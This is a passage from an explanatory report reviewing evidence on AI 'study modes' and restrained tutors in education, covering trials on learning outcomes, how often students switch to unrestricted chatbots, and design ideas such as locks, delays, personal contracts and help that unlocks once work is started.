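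Twenty students (15%) said they had used another chatbot. The share was highest with the Socratic assistant that could see their work, at 7 of 30 (23%), compared with 9% to 15% for the other three. This difference was not statistically significant. At the other students' overall rate, about four of the 30 would have used another chatbot, three fewer than did.

The evidence that students found this assistant unhelpful is firmer. They rated it 3.53 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks, while the others scored between 4.12 and 4.27, a significant difference. When Eastwood and colleagues asked the twenty students why they had gone elsewhere, 17 complained of inadequate guidance, four complained of going in circles, and one called the chatbot "super rigid".

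The true share was probably higher than 15%. The analysis left out students who never used the assigned assistant, so it missed anyone who went straight to ChatGPT. The figure also relies on students' own reports. In a small survey reported in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), students said they used AI on graded work much less than their classmates did. They may have been hiding their own use or exaggerating other people's.

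This 15% is hard to compare with the 50% who pressed "See Solution". The lecturer had approved the button and the software logged every press, whereas the Python students had to admit to using another chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues also couldn't see how many of their students used ChatGPT. The small effort of opening another tool may still help keep most people in the restraining mode.

Many more students reported using other tools in a course where they had little to hide. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the course, which allowed any AI and gave bonus points to students who documented their use. Of those who did, 80% used the course's own AstroTutor and 90% used ChatGPT. Many relied on AstroTutor to understand the material and theory, and went to general models partly because those answered more directly. The course allowed both, so they were hardly bypassing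 a restriction. They resemble the nurse who wants plain answers at work and guidance in the evening, except that they switched between products instead of modes.

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026), a physics professor, describes building a Socratic tutor for a class of about fifteen. Engelhardt judged it excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unguarded model was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's impression, without systematic data.

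Companies have focused on stopping users from leaving a restraining mode within their own products. When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, it gave parents and schools no way to require it (The Washington Times, 2025), though it has since added some. In November 2026, Microsoft announced a forthcoming option to restrict its assistant to tutoring, citing strong customer demand (*Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode*). Such a lock stops a student from switching to ordinary Copilot, but not from opening a different assistant at home. To find out how many students switch to other assistants because of the lock, a school could lock the mode for randomly chosen classes and compare how often each class visited other AI sites on school devices.

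### When leaving is a lapse and when it is good judgement

Not every exit should count as a failure, because the restraint may not suit the task. One of the programming students fully understood the first two problems and solved them without the button. On the third, the student didn't know how to check for the edges of the grid, didn't want to spend too long finding out, and looked at the solution. The log may contain exactly the same record for the student who "just got lazy."

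Considering what the student would have said beforehand helps to tell the cases apart, as it did with the statistics report at 2 a.m. But even a student who planned to leave the mode once hints stopped helping needs some idea of when that has happened.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor that would not solve problems. The study counted students as stuck after a mistake, a hesitant answer or a request for help, and as recovered if their next answer was completely correct. Students recovered straight away 39.7% of the time. Those still stuck on the third turn had a 26.2% chance of recovering with their next answer, and from the sixth turn onwards the chance was 18.8%. Students who stay stuck are probably weaker or have harder problems, so the decline doesn't show that waiting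 itself does harm. But a student who has failed six times in a row has good reason to doubt that another hint of the same kind will help.

When a tutor's question fails, a different kind of hint might help more than another question. After the tutor's first planned question failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time when it asked another and 39.8% of the time when it addressed their mistake instead. Many modes may not be able to switch approaches like this. Ahtisham and colleagues replayed 150 of these moments to an AI whose only teaching instruction was to guide the student without giving the answer, and it responded with a question every time. A fifth of the real sessions ended before the student began calculating, and in those sessions the tutor mostly kept returning to questions about basic concepts. The logs don't show how many of these students gave up and how many went to ChatGPT.

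What users do before and after leaving the mode also helps to distinguish judgement from a lapse. A student who makes several attempts, reads the solution and then redoes the problem without it has used it as a worked example, unlike one who pastes it in unread. Whether the student comes back also matters. Of the 440 programming students who used "See Solution", 318 did not use it on every task, so most of them had not abandoned the restraint altogether. A company could measure this in its own logs by counting the attempts before each exit and checking whether the user turned the mode back on for the next problem.

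It is hardest to judge whether weaker students were right to leave the mode. They were the most likely to take all three solutions, and they probably had the best reasons to, since they were stuck more often. But students who know little about a subject also tend to overestimate how much they know, so they are poor judges of whether they have struggled enough or whether reading a solution has taught them the method. Leaving the mode can be a sensible response to hints that no longer help and also the start of a habit the student would regret.

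## Are people who use these modes better off?

A student has reason to regret leaving study mode only if it was helping, which depends on what they would have used instead. Study mode should be compared with no AI if the student would otherwise read a textbook alone, and with ordinary ChatGPT if they would otherwise use that to get answers instead of hints. If hints are better than answers, it also matters whether the student or the system should decide when the hints stop.

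Researchers have tested all of these comparisons in randomised experiments, mostly with restraint modes or similar tutors. A tutor can be better than a textbook and still worse than an ordinary chatbot, so the results are not interchangeable, though people often cite them as if they were.

### Restrained AI compared with no AI

OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, and reported early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). A control group studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode, in nominally 40-minute sessions before each exam.

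In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. This difference is relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, the study mode group would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience the difference also favoured study mode, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish it from chance. Technical problems had reduced the time some study mode students spent studying.

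Both are intention-to-treat results, meaning that OpenAI compared everyone it had offered study mode, including students who hardly used it, with everyone in the control group. Diligent students are probably more likely to use a study tool, so comparing only actual users with the control group would count the effect of their diligence as an effect of the tool. But an intention-to-treat result usually understates how much the tool helps those who use it, as with the accounts offered to smokers in the Philippines.

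OpenAI's trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show that study mode is better than the default. Ordinary ChatGPT might have raised microeconomics scores by 5% or by 25%. The trial also can't show what happens when students choose the mode, because OpenAI assigned it to them.

A later and larger OpenAI trial, described in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), tested ordinary ChatGPT rather than study mode. More than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University wrote marketing recommendations for the university shop. The researchers gave some of them GPT-4o, some a lesson in causal reasoning, some both and some neither. Access to ChatGPT improved the recommendations, raising grades by almost a full point on a five-point scale. But the students who had ChatGPT used it while doing the graded work, so the trial doesn't show that they could write better recommendations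 without it.

Google's Guided Learning raised test scores in a longer trial in Sierra Leone, which Contractor and Reyes summarise in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Researchers randomly chose which of 48 maths classrooms would use the mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. On a test without AI, students in those classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students who had standard lessons. That is a large effect for education, where the median across 747 randomised trials is 0.10. Stronger students gained most, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). As in Lucknow, teachers ran the sessions, so students couldn't leave the mode when the work became tedious.

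Two university trials reached opposite conclusions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. Many of the tools were coaches that asked Socratic questions, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations.

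Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. It also reduced students' participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a result that could more easily be due to chance.

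Li and colleagues credit their better result to letting instructors design the tools. This is plausible, because an instructor can adapt a tool to the course and fix it when students complain. But none of their classes received a centrally designed tool, so the trial doesn't test that explanation. It also couldn't separate the effect of Socratic coaches from that of the simulations, practice questions and course guides that other instructors built. The outcome measures differed too. Final grades usually include coursework, so a student who skips online activities may lose marks without having learned less.

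Many undergraduates already use AI, so the control students in both trials probably studied with it too. A university trial that compares an AI tutor with "no tutor" is therefore partly comparing it with whatever chatbot students already use. Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise from one trial, contrasting the discouraging university result with the same researcher's more hopeful study of struggling middle-school students.

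### Restrained AI compared with ordinary AI

The best-known evidence that a restraint protects learning comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Some students practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others practised with GPT Tutor, whose guardrails made it give hints instead of solutions, and a control group practised without AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

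During practice, GPT Base raised students' marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the AI as a "crutch" when it had no guardrails.

Students who practised with GPT Tutor, the restrained AI, more than doubled their practice marks but did no better in the exam than classmates who had used a textbook and no AI. The guardrails did prevent the 17% drop in exam marks seen among students who used ordinary AI. Contractor and Reyes convert that drop to 0.19 standard deviations, or about five marks out of 100, which is smaller than 17% suggests.

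GPT Tutor also had hints designed by teachers, which GPT Base lacked, so some of GPT Tutor's advantage may have come from better information rather than from withholding solutions. A fairer test of withholding would give both tools the teachers' material and let only one of them reveal the solution.

A second experiment found no advantage in using a more restrained AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich, in which programming students spent 90 minutes on a Java exercise. One group used Iris, an AI tutor that guided them, another used ordinary ChatGPT, and a control group used no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group. On a supervised test without AI, however, neither had learned more than the control group, and students who had used Iris did no better than those who had used ChatGPT.

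Contractor and Reyes found four more experiments that steered learners towards better use of the same AI, but these changed what the learners did instead of how the AI behaved. Requiring notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, and a structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78, though with only 95 students. Written guidance helped by 0.22 in one experiment, but in another it led students to paste in fewer questions without improving their exam scores. In the small course in Tehran that Amanlou and colleagues studied, the guided group did better on quizzes without AI, but the unrestricted group had the highest average in the last practice session.

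How much a restraint can help also depends on how much harm ordinary AI does, which is sometimes none. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who could use ordinary AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later result is less certain. On average, there was no loss for a hints-only mode to prevent. But the laboratory setting kept study time nearly equal, and at home many students would have used ChatGPT to finish sooner.

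### Who should decide when the restraint applies?

Unlike the tutors in most of these trials, a mode with an off switch lets the user end the restraint at any time. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested the effect of this freedom in a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess students (*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, 2025). Students played training games against a computer set to their own level. The software automatically alerted all of them when the next move was critical, without giving the move. The only difference was that a randomly chosen group also had a button to ask for the best move whenever they liked.

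Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers. Students with the button played better during training but worse when tested without it. They asked for help about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. They also completed 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. They gained only 30%, which suggests that they also learned less from each game.

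The students knew the button was bad for them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said pressing it made training less rewarding. Highly motivated students lost less, but skilled players were as prone to overuse as beginners. The gap was still there when the researchers retested the students some weeks after training ended.

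This is the closest experiment to the case of the student who turns study mode off at 2 a.m. On reflection, the chess students wanted to think for themselves, but they still pressed the button at difficult positions. However, nobody asked them at the start whether they wanted a version without the button. Students who chose that version might have been those who would press the button less than average, or those who expected to press it too much.

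An experiment in Berlin suggests the opposite. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an extract from an economics textbook. One group could question an AI tutor throughout, a second could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes, and a third had only the extract. The researchers had predicted that the ten-minute wait would help, because students with immediate access might skip the reading.

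Instead, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book, and 0.21 higher than those who had to wait. The group that waited did not score significantly higher than the group without AI. If waiting made no difference, a gap as large as 0.21 would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that waiting did harm is moderate. There is stronger evidence that it didn't help much, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage of unrestricted access over waiting runs from about −0.01 to 0.42. Any benefit from waiting was probably very small.

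Students with unrestricted access still read the book, for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, and they asked more questions as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the wait interrupted a sensible way of working, in which students clear up each confusion as it arises.

### Why the chess and economics results differ

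The experiments in chess and economics both varied how freely students could use AI, but little else about them was the same:

| | Chess | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 25 minutes |
| What students could ask for | The best move | Anything about the text |
| What the restricted group had | Automatic alerts at critical moments | No AI for the first ten minutes |
| Reason to do well | Getting better at chess | 25 cents for each correct answer |
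| Which group did better | Restricted | Unrestricted |

The most likely explanation is that the AI replaced different kinds of work. A chess student who sees the best move misses the practice of finding it, whereas an economics student who gets an explanation of a paragraph still has to understand and remember it. The same distinction fits two of the comparisons with ordinary AI. Students did worse when they could get solutions to maths exercises, and better when they used ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic. It fits the Java trial less well, because unrestricted ChatGPT could write the code but still did no measurable harm.

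If this is right, the same student might benefit from a restraint when she works on her problem sheet but be slowed down by it when she reads the textbook. A mode that applies to a whole conversation would often be wrong for one of these tasks.

The length of the experiments probably matters too. The chess students took weeks to reach 11 requests per game, and a habit like that can't develop in 25 minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have found harm after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI.

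The restrictions also differed greatly in quality. The chess software responded to the position on the board, whereas everyone in Berlin had to wait ten minutes, including students who were confused after two minutes. So it may be better for a system to decide when help comes if it has information about the learner's situation, and worse if it applies a fixed rule. Neither experiment tested this directly, but researchers could do so by running the chess programme with a third group that receives alerts at fixed intervals.

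Students may also differ in how well they handle freedom. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, ran two five-week physics experiments at a Chinese high school. In one experiment, students chose when and how to get AI feedback, and those with high marks improved by 0.38 standard deviations. Among weaker students, this on-demand help reduced autonomy, a measure of how far students manage their own learning. In the other experiment, the AI's hints were compulsory, and it was the weaker students whose marks improved.

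The other experiments contradict the simple rule that result would support, which is to give strong students freedom and weak ones structure. Skill didn't protect the chess players, and in Berlin the students who knew least at the start gained most from the AI. Self-control may matter more than ability. The Berlin students who said they rarely procrastinated gained 0.35 standard deviations from the AI, while those who said they often did gained little. All of these comparisons are between small subgroups, so they are better used to suggest further tests than to decide who gets a switch.

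### Wanting to learn and knowing how

The Berlin experiment also raises a problem for the idea of a reflective preference. Fischer and colleagues asked the students how long someone should read before turning to the AI, and the average answer was between 15 and 17 minutes. The students who had to wait came closest to following that advice, but they scored no better than students without AI. They enjoyed preparing for the test more than the control group did, and they were somewhat overconfident about how much they had gained.

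These students would probably have chosen the wait calmly and might well have endorsed it afterwards, even though it would have been the wrong choice for them. The chess students made a different mistake, because their considered opinion was right but they clicked against it. A person can know that they want to learn and be wrong about which setting will help. The argument for user choice relies on people knowing their own values better than the provider does, but choosing a mode also requires knowledge of how people learn, and a provider with good experiments may know more about that.

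Experience helps with some of these mistakes. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated the gain at 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether students benefit. In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose but course ratings didn't, so a company that judged its study mode by users' ratings could miss a benefit.

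### When people choose how to use AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reported three experiments with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the questions. In the fraction tasks it already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and had everyone answer the last three questions alone. They used a skip button to measure whether people gave up.

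In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three questions and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. People who couldn't do fractions could pass that check only with the AI's help, so the AI group probably included more of them.

The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, people who had been given the AI solved 76% of the last questions and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for those who had not. The harm therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain. Nobody tested the participants again later. They also received the same pay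 however well they did, so they had less reason to persist than a student with an exam coming.

These experiments compare ordinary AI with no AI. They bear on restraint modes because participants could use the AI as they liked, and those in the second experiment said how they had used it:

| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
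| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no AI available) | – | 77% | 7% |

The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final questions, 12 percentage points more than the control group, even though both groups did the fractions alone. The AI can't have caused that gap if they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, although the short test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups. Similar differences might separate the people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm that asking for hints doesn't, or that a mode which gave only hints would have protected the 61%.

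The same kind of sorting could explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, and it probably explains the lower exam marks of the programming students who always used "See Solution". Contractor and Reyes' students sorted themselves similarly. Those who had ChatGPT write for them submitted excellent essays, but their advantage was gone a week later, without AI. However, only 9% of the AI users relied on it entirely in this way, and they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

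The same difficulty arises with study mode. If its users get better marks than other students, the mode may have helped them, or conscientious students may be more likely to turn it on.

### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have let people choose between a restraint mode and an ordinary assistant and then measured how much they learned. OpenAI's and Google's trials assigned the mode, the chess students couldn't choose their version, and the persistence experiments let people choose how to use the AI but didn't offer a mode. So there is good evidence on how some restraints affect the average student, but almost none on how they affect someone who asks for one.

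A trial could separate the effect of a mode from the kind of person who chooses it. Researchers would first ask every student which version of ChatGPT they wanted for the term. They would then give half the students their choice and assign the other half a version at random. Within the random half, they could compare students who asked for study mode and got it with students who asked for it but got ordinary ChatGPT. This would show whether the mode helps people who want it. The same comparison among students who asked for ordinary ChatGPT would show whether they would have learned more in study mode.

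Such a trial would be expensive if few students chose study mode. If 30% of 1,000 students asked for it, about 150 of them would be in the random half, with about 75 assigned to each version. If only 5% asked for it, each version would have about a dozen students. A university would struggle to recruit enough students, but OpenAI or Google could invite students who already use their products.

To find out whether an optional mode helps, researchers would have to let some of the students assigned to study mode turn it off, because a locked mode may help people who would leave an unlocked one. They would also need to record when students left and came back, and test them without AI at the end of term and again some months later. OpenAI is working with Estonia on a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, which would be large enough and will last several months. The announcement describes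 measures of persistence, motivation and memory, but doesn't mention letting students choose between modes.

The case for user choice would be hardest to defend if students who asked for ordinary ChatGPT learned more in study mode. They might still have had good reasons to refuse it, such as a job that left them little time to study. But if they refused because they thought they would learn more without it, letting them choose would have worked against their own goal.

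## Why does a switch that is easy to turn off give way, and what holds better?

The chess students knew that asking for the best move was bad for them, yet they asked more and more often. The simplest explanation is that they gave in to temptation. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, the economists Fudenberg and Levine (2026) offer a model in which temptation also harms people who resist it, because resisting takes effort, and a more attractive option takes more effort to resist. An AI can therefore change how people work even if they never use it.

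### The cost of an option left unused

The model follows a junior researcher who chooses between two projects in each period. The short project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. The long one pays nothing now but more than 1 in the next period. The researcher can work alone or hand either project to an AI, which is more likely to succeed than an unskilled person. Working alone builds skill, and using the AI does not. The payoff from one period's choice is:

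payoff = r(now) − α(τ − r(now))² + δ · r(next)

Here r(now) and r(next) are the rewards the researcher can expect from the chosen option immediately and in the next period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the researcher gives to next period's rewards, and α is the severity of their self-control problem. The best immediate reward available is τ, so τ − r(now) is the immediate reward they give up. Because the formula squares this gap, giving up twice as much takes four times as much effort.

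Suppose the researcher has a 0.4 chance of success alone and 0.9 with AI. Let α be 0.5, and let the long project's reward, already multiplied by δ, be 1.5 (Fudenberg and Levine call this G). Without AI, the best immediate reward is the short project's 0.4, so τ is 0.4. Choosing the short project takes no self-control and is worth 0.40. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.52, so the researcher chooses it.

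Now the AI becomes available, and the researcher decides not to use it. The chances of success without it are the same as before, but τ rises to 0.9 because the AI could probably finish the short project today. The short project without AI is now worth 0.4 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.275, and the long one 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.195. The researcher therefore switches to the short project because the AI is available, even though they don't use it.

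| | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| No AI within reach | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| AI within reach but unused | 0.275 | 0.195 |
| AI used | 0.90 | 0.945 |

These one-period values leave out the later benefit of becoming skilled. Without that benefit, everyone would use the AI, since the bottom row has the highest numbers. With these figures, a skilled researcher gets 1 in every later period, while one who keeps relying on the AI gets 0.945. Only a patient researcher, with a δ above about 0.92, would work alone to gain that difference. A less patient one would hand the long project to the AI and never become skilled.

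The reversal depends on squaring the gap. If the effort of resisting rose in proportion to the gap, both unaided projects would lose 0.25 when the AI arrived, and their order would stay the same. Fudenberg and Levine take the steeper rise in effort from earlier theory on self-control and don't measure it in people who use AI.

Other evidence is mixed on whether an option is a burden even when people don't use it. In the fraction experiment, people who ignored the AI beside them did better than people who had none, which is hard to explain if resisting it is a large burden. But they chose to ignore it, and may have found that easy. Having an option within reach can also calm people, as it did Schelling's smokers with their three-hour rule.

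AI can also encourage learning in this model, because it makes staying unskilled less attractive. A skilled researcher is certain to succeed at the short project, so skill raises τ to 1 and makes the long project harder to stick to. If G is 4 and α is 3.5, staying unskilled is worth 1.04 per period without AI, compared with 1 for being skilled, so the researcher avoids learning. With AI available, an unskilled researcher can get at most 0.9, so a patient one learns. They end up more skilled but slightly worse off than they would be without AI.

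### A click, a delay and a lock

Fudenberg and Levine don't discuss modes, and their model treats all AI as one kind of tool, so applying it to study mode is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The statistics student's long project is working through the analysis herself, and τ depends on how easily she can get a finished answer.

OpenAI says that web users can leave ChatGPT's study mode by pressing Backspace once. The finished answer is therefore still easy to get, and τ stays close to 0.9. Study mode saves her from having to ask for hints, but she still has to resist asking for answers. She might also keep it on all evening but drift from the hard analysis to some easy exercises, which would look like perfect compliance in OpenAI's logs.

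A lock that put finished answers completely out of reach would bring τ back to 0.4 and make the long project worth 0.52 again. Weaker measures could also help. If leaving the mode takes some trouble, we can subtract that trouble from the value of the answer. With the numbers above, the long project regains its lead once τ falls below 0.7, so the trouble has to cancel out more than a fifth of the answer's value, which a single keypress is unlikely to do.

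A delay works differently, because only immediate rewards tempt people in this model. If the student has to wait three hours for an answer, the answer no longer counts towards τ when she asks. But when the three hours are up, the answer is available immediately and τ returns to 0.9. She could also get around the delay by requesting a release every afternoon, just in case. To prevent this, the assistant could ask her to confirm the request when the wait ends and cancel it if she doesn't reply within a few minutes.

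τ depends on the best option she can reach, including outside ChatGPT. If she can easily open another chatbot that would succeed 85% of the time, locking ChatGPT lowers τ only from 0.9 to 0.85, and the short project still ranks higher.

### People who foresee their lapses

The researcher in the model knows exactly how bad their self-control is. A student with the same self-knowledge would want a lock in September even if she were sure she would never leave study mode, because it would save her the effort of resisting. In the example, that saving raises the value of her evening from 0.275 to 0.52.

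A student who overrates her self-control would underestimate the value of a lock. Suppose her α is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.1. She expects the long project to be worth 0.519 with answers within reach and 0.584 with a lock, a gain of 0.065. The true gain is 0.245, nearly four times as much. She might turn on an ordinary study mode, which has no downside for her, but decline a lock because it seems a nuisance.

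Economists call people who foresee their lapses "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". An optional lock will mainly attract sophisticated students, but an assistant could reach naive ones too by offering a lock after a lapse. If a student has left study mode at 2 a.m. three times this month, the assistant could ask her the next afternoon whether she wants to lock the mode on that night. She would then be calm and have recent evidence about her own behaviour.

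Sophisticated people might also want a lock to spare themselves the effort of resisting temptation, as in Fudenberg and Levine's theory. Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the older theory of present bias, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards, but an option they don't take doesn't burden them, so a lock helps only those who would otherwise lapse. Researchers could compare the two theories by offering locks to students who never leave study mode. If many accepted, that would suggest that resisting itself takes effort, although some might accept just to be safe.

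### Written contracts

A promise to oneself is a gentler alternative to a lock. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, tried this with 217 students on an intermediate Python course at a large American university. In the second week, each student wrote down what they wanted from the course and when they would use AI. Many wrote if-then rules, such as asking for help only after being stuck for 30 to 40 minutes. They revisited their contracts after the two midterm exams, in weeks 5 and 11. The course allowed AI as long as students disclosed it, and nobody enforced the contracts. Students earned a small part of their grade for completing the reflections, whatever they wrote.

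Of the 185 students who completed the last reflection, 58% said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Many of them had arrived without a settled approach. Another 25% already had one, and the contract only recorded it. Contracts may therefore work better for students who are forming a habit than for those who need to break one, as earlier research on if-then plans also found.

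The contract often failed when students were under pressure or had stopped thinking about it. In the last reflection, 13% said they had forgotten it between checkpoints, and 11% said they valued their rules but had abandoned them, for example after starting an assignment too late. These groups can overlap. Forgetting was probably more common than 13%, since that figure excludes the 32 students who skipped the last reflection. The study had no comparison group and relied on students' own accounts, so the 58% refers to a change in thinking, not behaviour.

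In the model, a contract does not change τ. Padiyath and colleagues observe that students needed self-control in hundreds of decisions to follow the rules, but needed none to use AI freely. The contract was also in the wrong place, because it was in a Google document that students opened three times in the semester rather than in the window where they typed their questions.

But a contract can make people more aware of their lapses, because it gives them a record of what they intended. In the last reflection, two students asked for something firmer than the contract they had just tried. One suggested "a screen limit" on AI use, and the other wanted a tool that would ask questions before giving the correct code.

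Some people who used AI heavily were not breaking a promise. One student wrote that, with so little time, they would rather get the points without understanding the work, because they wanted a degree and a well-paid job. A contract can record that choice, but a lock imposed by the university would override it.

### Help that users unlock by starting the work

A designer can make full help available only after people have begun the work, instead of asking them to hold back. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Who Thinks First?*, with 398 paid adults who wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week. One group could use an ordinary chatbot from the start. Another began with an assistant that followed the approach of Google's Guided Learning, and could switch to the ordinary chatbot once a language model found a position and a supporting claim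 in their draft. A ring on the screen filled as the writer made progress.

Su and colleagues added a third group to separate the effect of starting the work from the effect of waiting. This group's ordinary chatbot was meant to unlock on a timer, with each person's wait matched to that of someone who had unlocked the chatbot by writing. A fourth group had no AI. Afterwards, everyone judged without AI whether eight passages represented the same sources correctly.

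| | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by writing | Unlocked by a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the AI | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who had to start the essay themselves to unlock the chatbot copied much less from it than people who had it from the start. They spent about five minutes more on writing and about five minutes less on judging the passages, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total. They also reported more effort, but not significantly more frustration.

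Of the 107 people who could unlock the chatbot by writing, 98 did so, but only 46 of those then sent it a message. The other 52 may no longer have needed it. Inertia may also have played a part, because the interface stayed in the guided mode until the writer switched it. Either way, a restraint can still hold many people after it becomes optional.

A fixed delay is crude because it unlocks the chatbot whether or not the person has started writing. Among the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked on schedule, only 22 had written a position and a supporting claim by then, and 16 had an empty page. Even so, these 60 people copied about as little as those who had unlocked the chatbot by writing. Most of the reduction in copying therefore seems to come from starting in the guided mode and waiting, rather than from having to write to unlock the chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues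 recruited the timer group later, and a software fault kept the chatbot from unlocking for 14 of its members.

The benefits were also modest. People who had unlocked the chatbot by writing were better than the ordinary chatbot group at naming the type of error once they had spotted one (90% against 78%). But they weren't significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones, and nobody tested whether they could write a better essay alone. The study window also blocked copying and pasting to and from other programs, so using an outside chatbot was harder than it would be at home, and the writers didn't have a deadline the next morning.

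Requiring writers to start the essay themselves keeps a finished one out of reach at the empty page, when many people would most like to hand the work over. By the time it becomes available, they have an argument of their own to develop. A determined student could presumably satisfy the requirement with two quick sentences, but unlike pressing Backspace, that would at least add something to the essay.

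### Access timed by an algorithm

A system could also determine when each student is ready for help. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, used simulated students to train an algorithm to do this, rewarding it for giving access after a struggle and penalising it for giving access too early. They then tested it on 105 university students, who read three texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions after each. The algorithm tracked failed attempts, time spent and earlier use of AI, and opened a chatbot when it calculated that access would help.

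The students did a group drawing exercise to clear their short-term memory, then took an 8-point test without AI. Those who had timed access to AI averaged 5.11, and those who could use it throughout averaged 4.03. But students who never had AI averaged 5.25, and the small gap between them and the timed group could easily be chance.

The algorithm mainly reduced how much students used AI. Students with timed access sent an average of 2.5 requests, and 43% of them never used AI, while students with open access averaged 11.3 requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using less AI than for timing its use well. A group given the same amount of access at random moments would have separated the two effects, much as the timer group did in the essay experiment.

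Two features of the design may have made open access look worse than it is. The experimenter strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever it was available, and many would probably have used it less without that encouragement. Rotter and colleagues also gave everyone in the same workshop the same kind of access, and with only nine workshops, one unusually weak or tired group could have shifted an average.

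In Berlin, by contrast, students with free access did better than those who had to wait. The tasks may explain the difference. Rotter and colleagues' students could paste the questions in front of them into the chatbot, and some did. The economics students in Berlin were preparing for a test whose questions they hadn't seen, so they had less to paste.

Still, the timed group did about as well as students with no AI while keeping some access to it. They also made fewer mistakes during practice, though this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for gender. If later studies confirm that the two groups perform similarly, timed access would be easier to accept than a ban, since students could get help when badly stuck.

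### Study hours and required study mode

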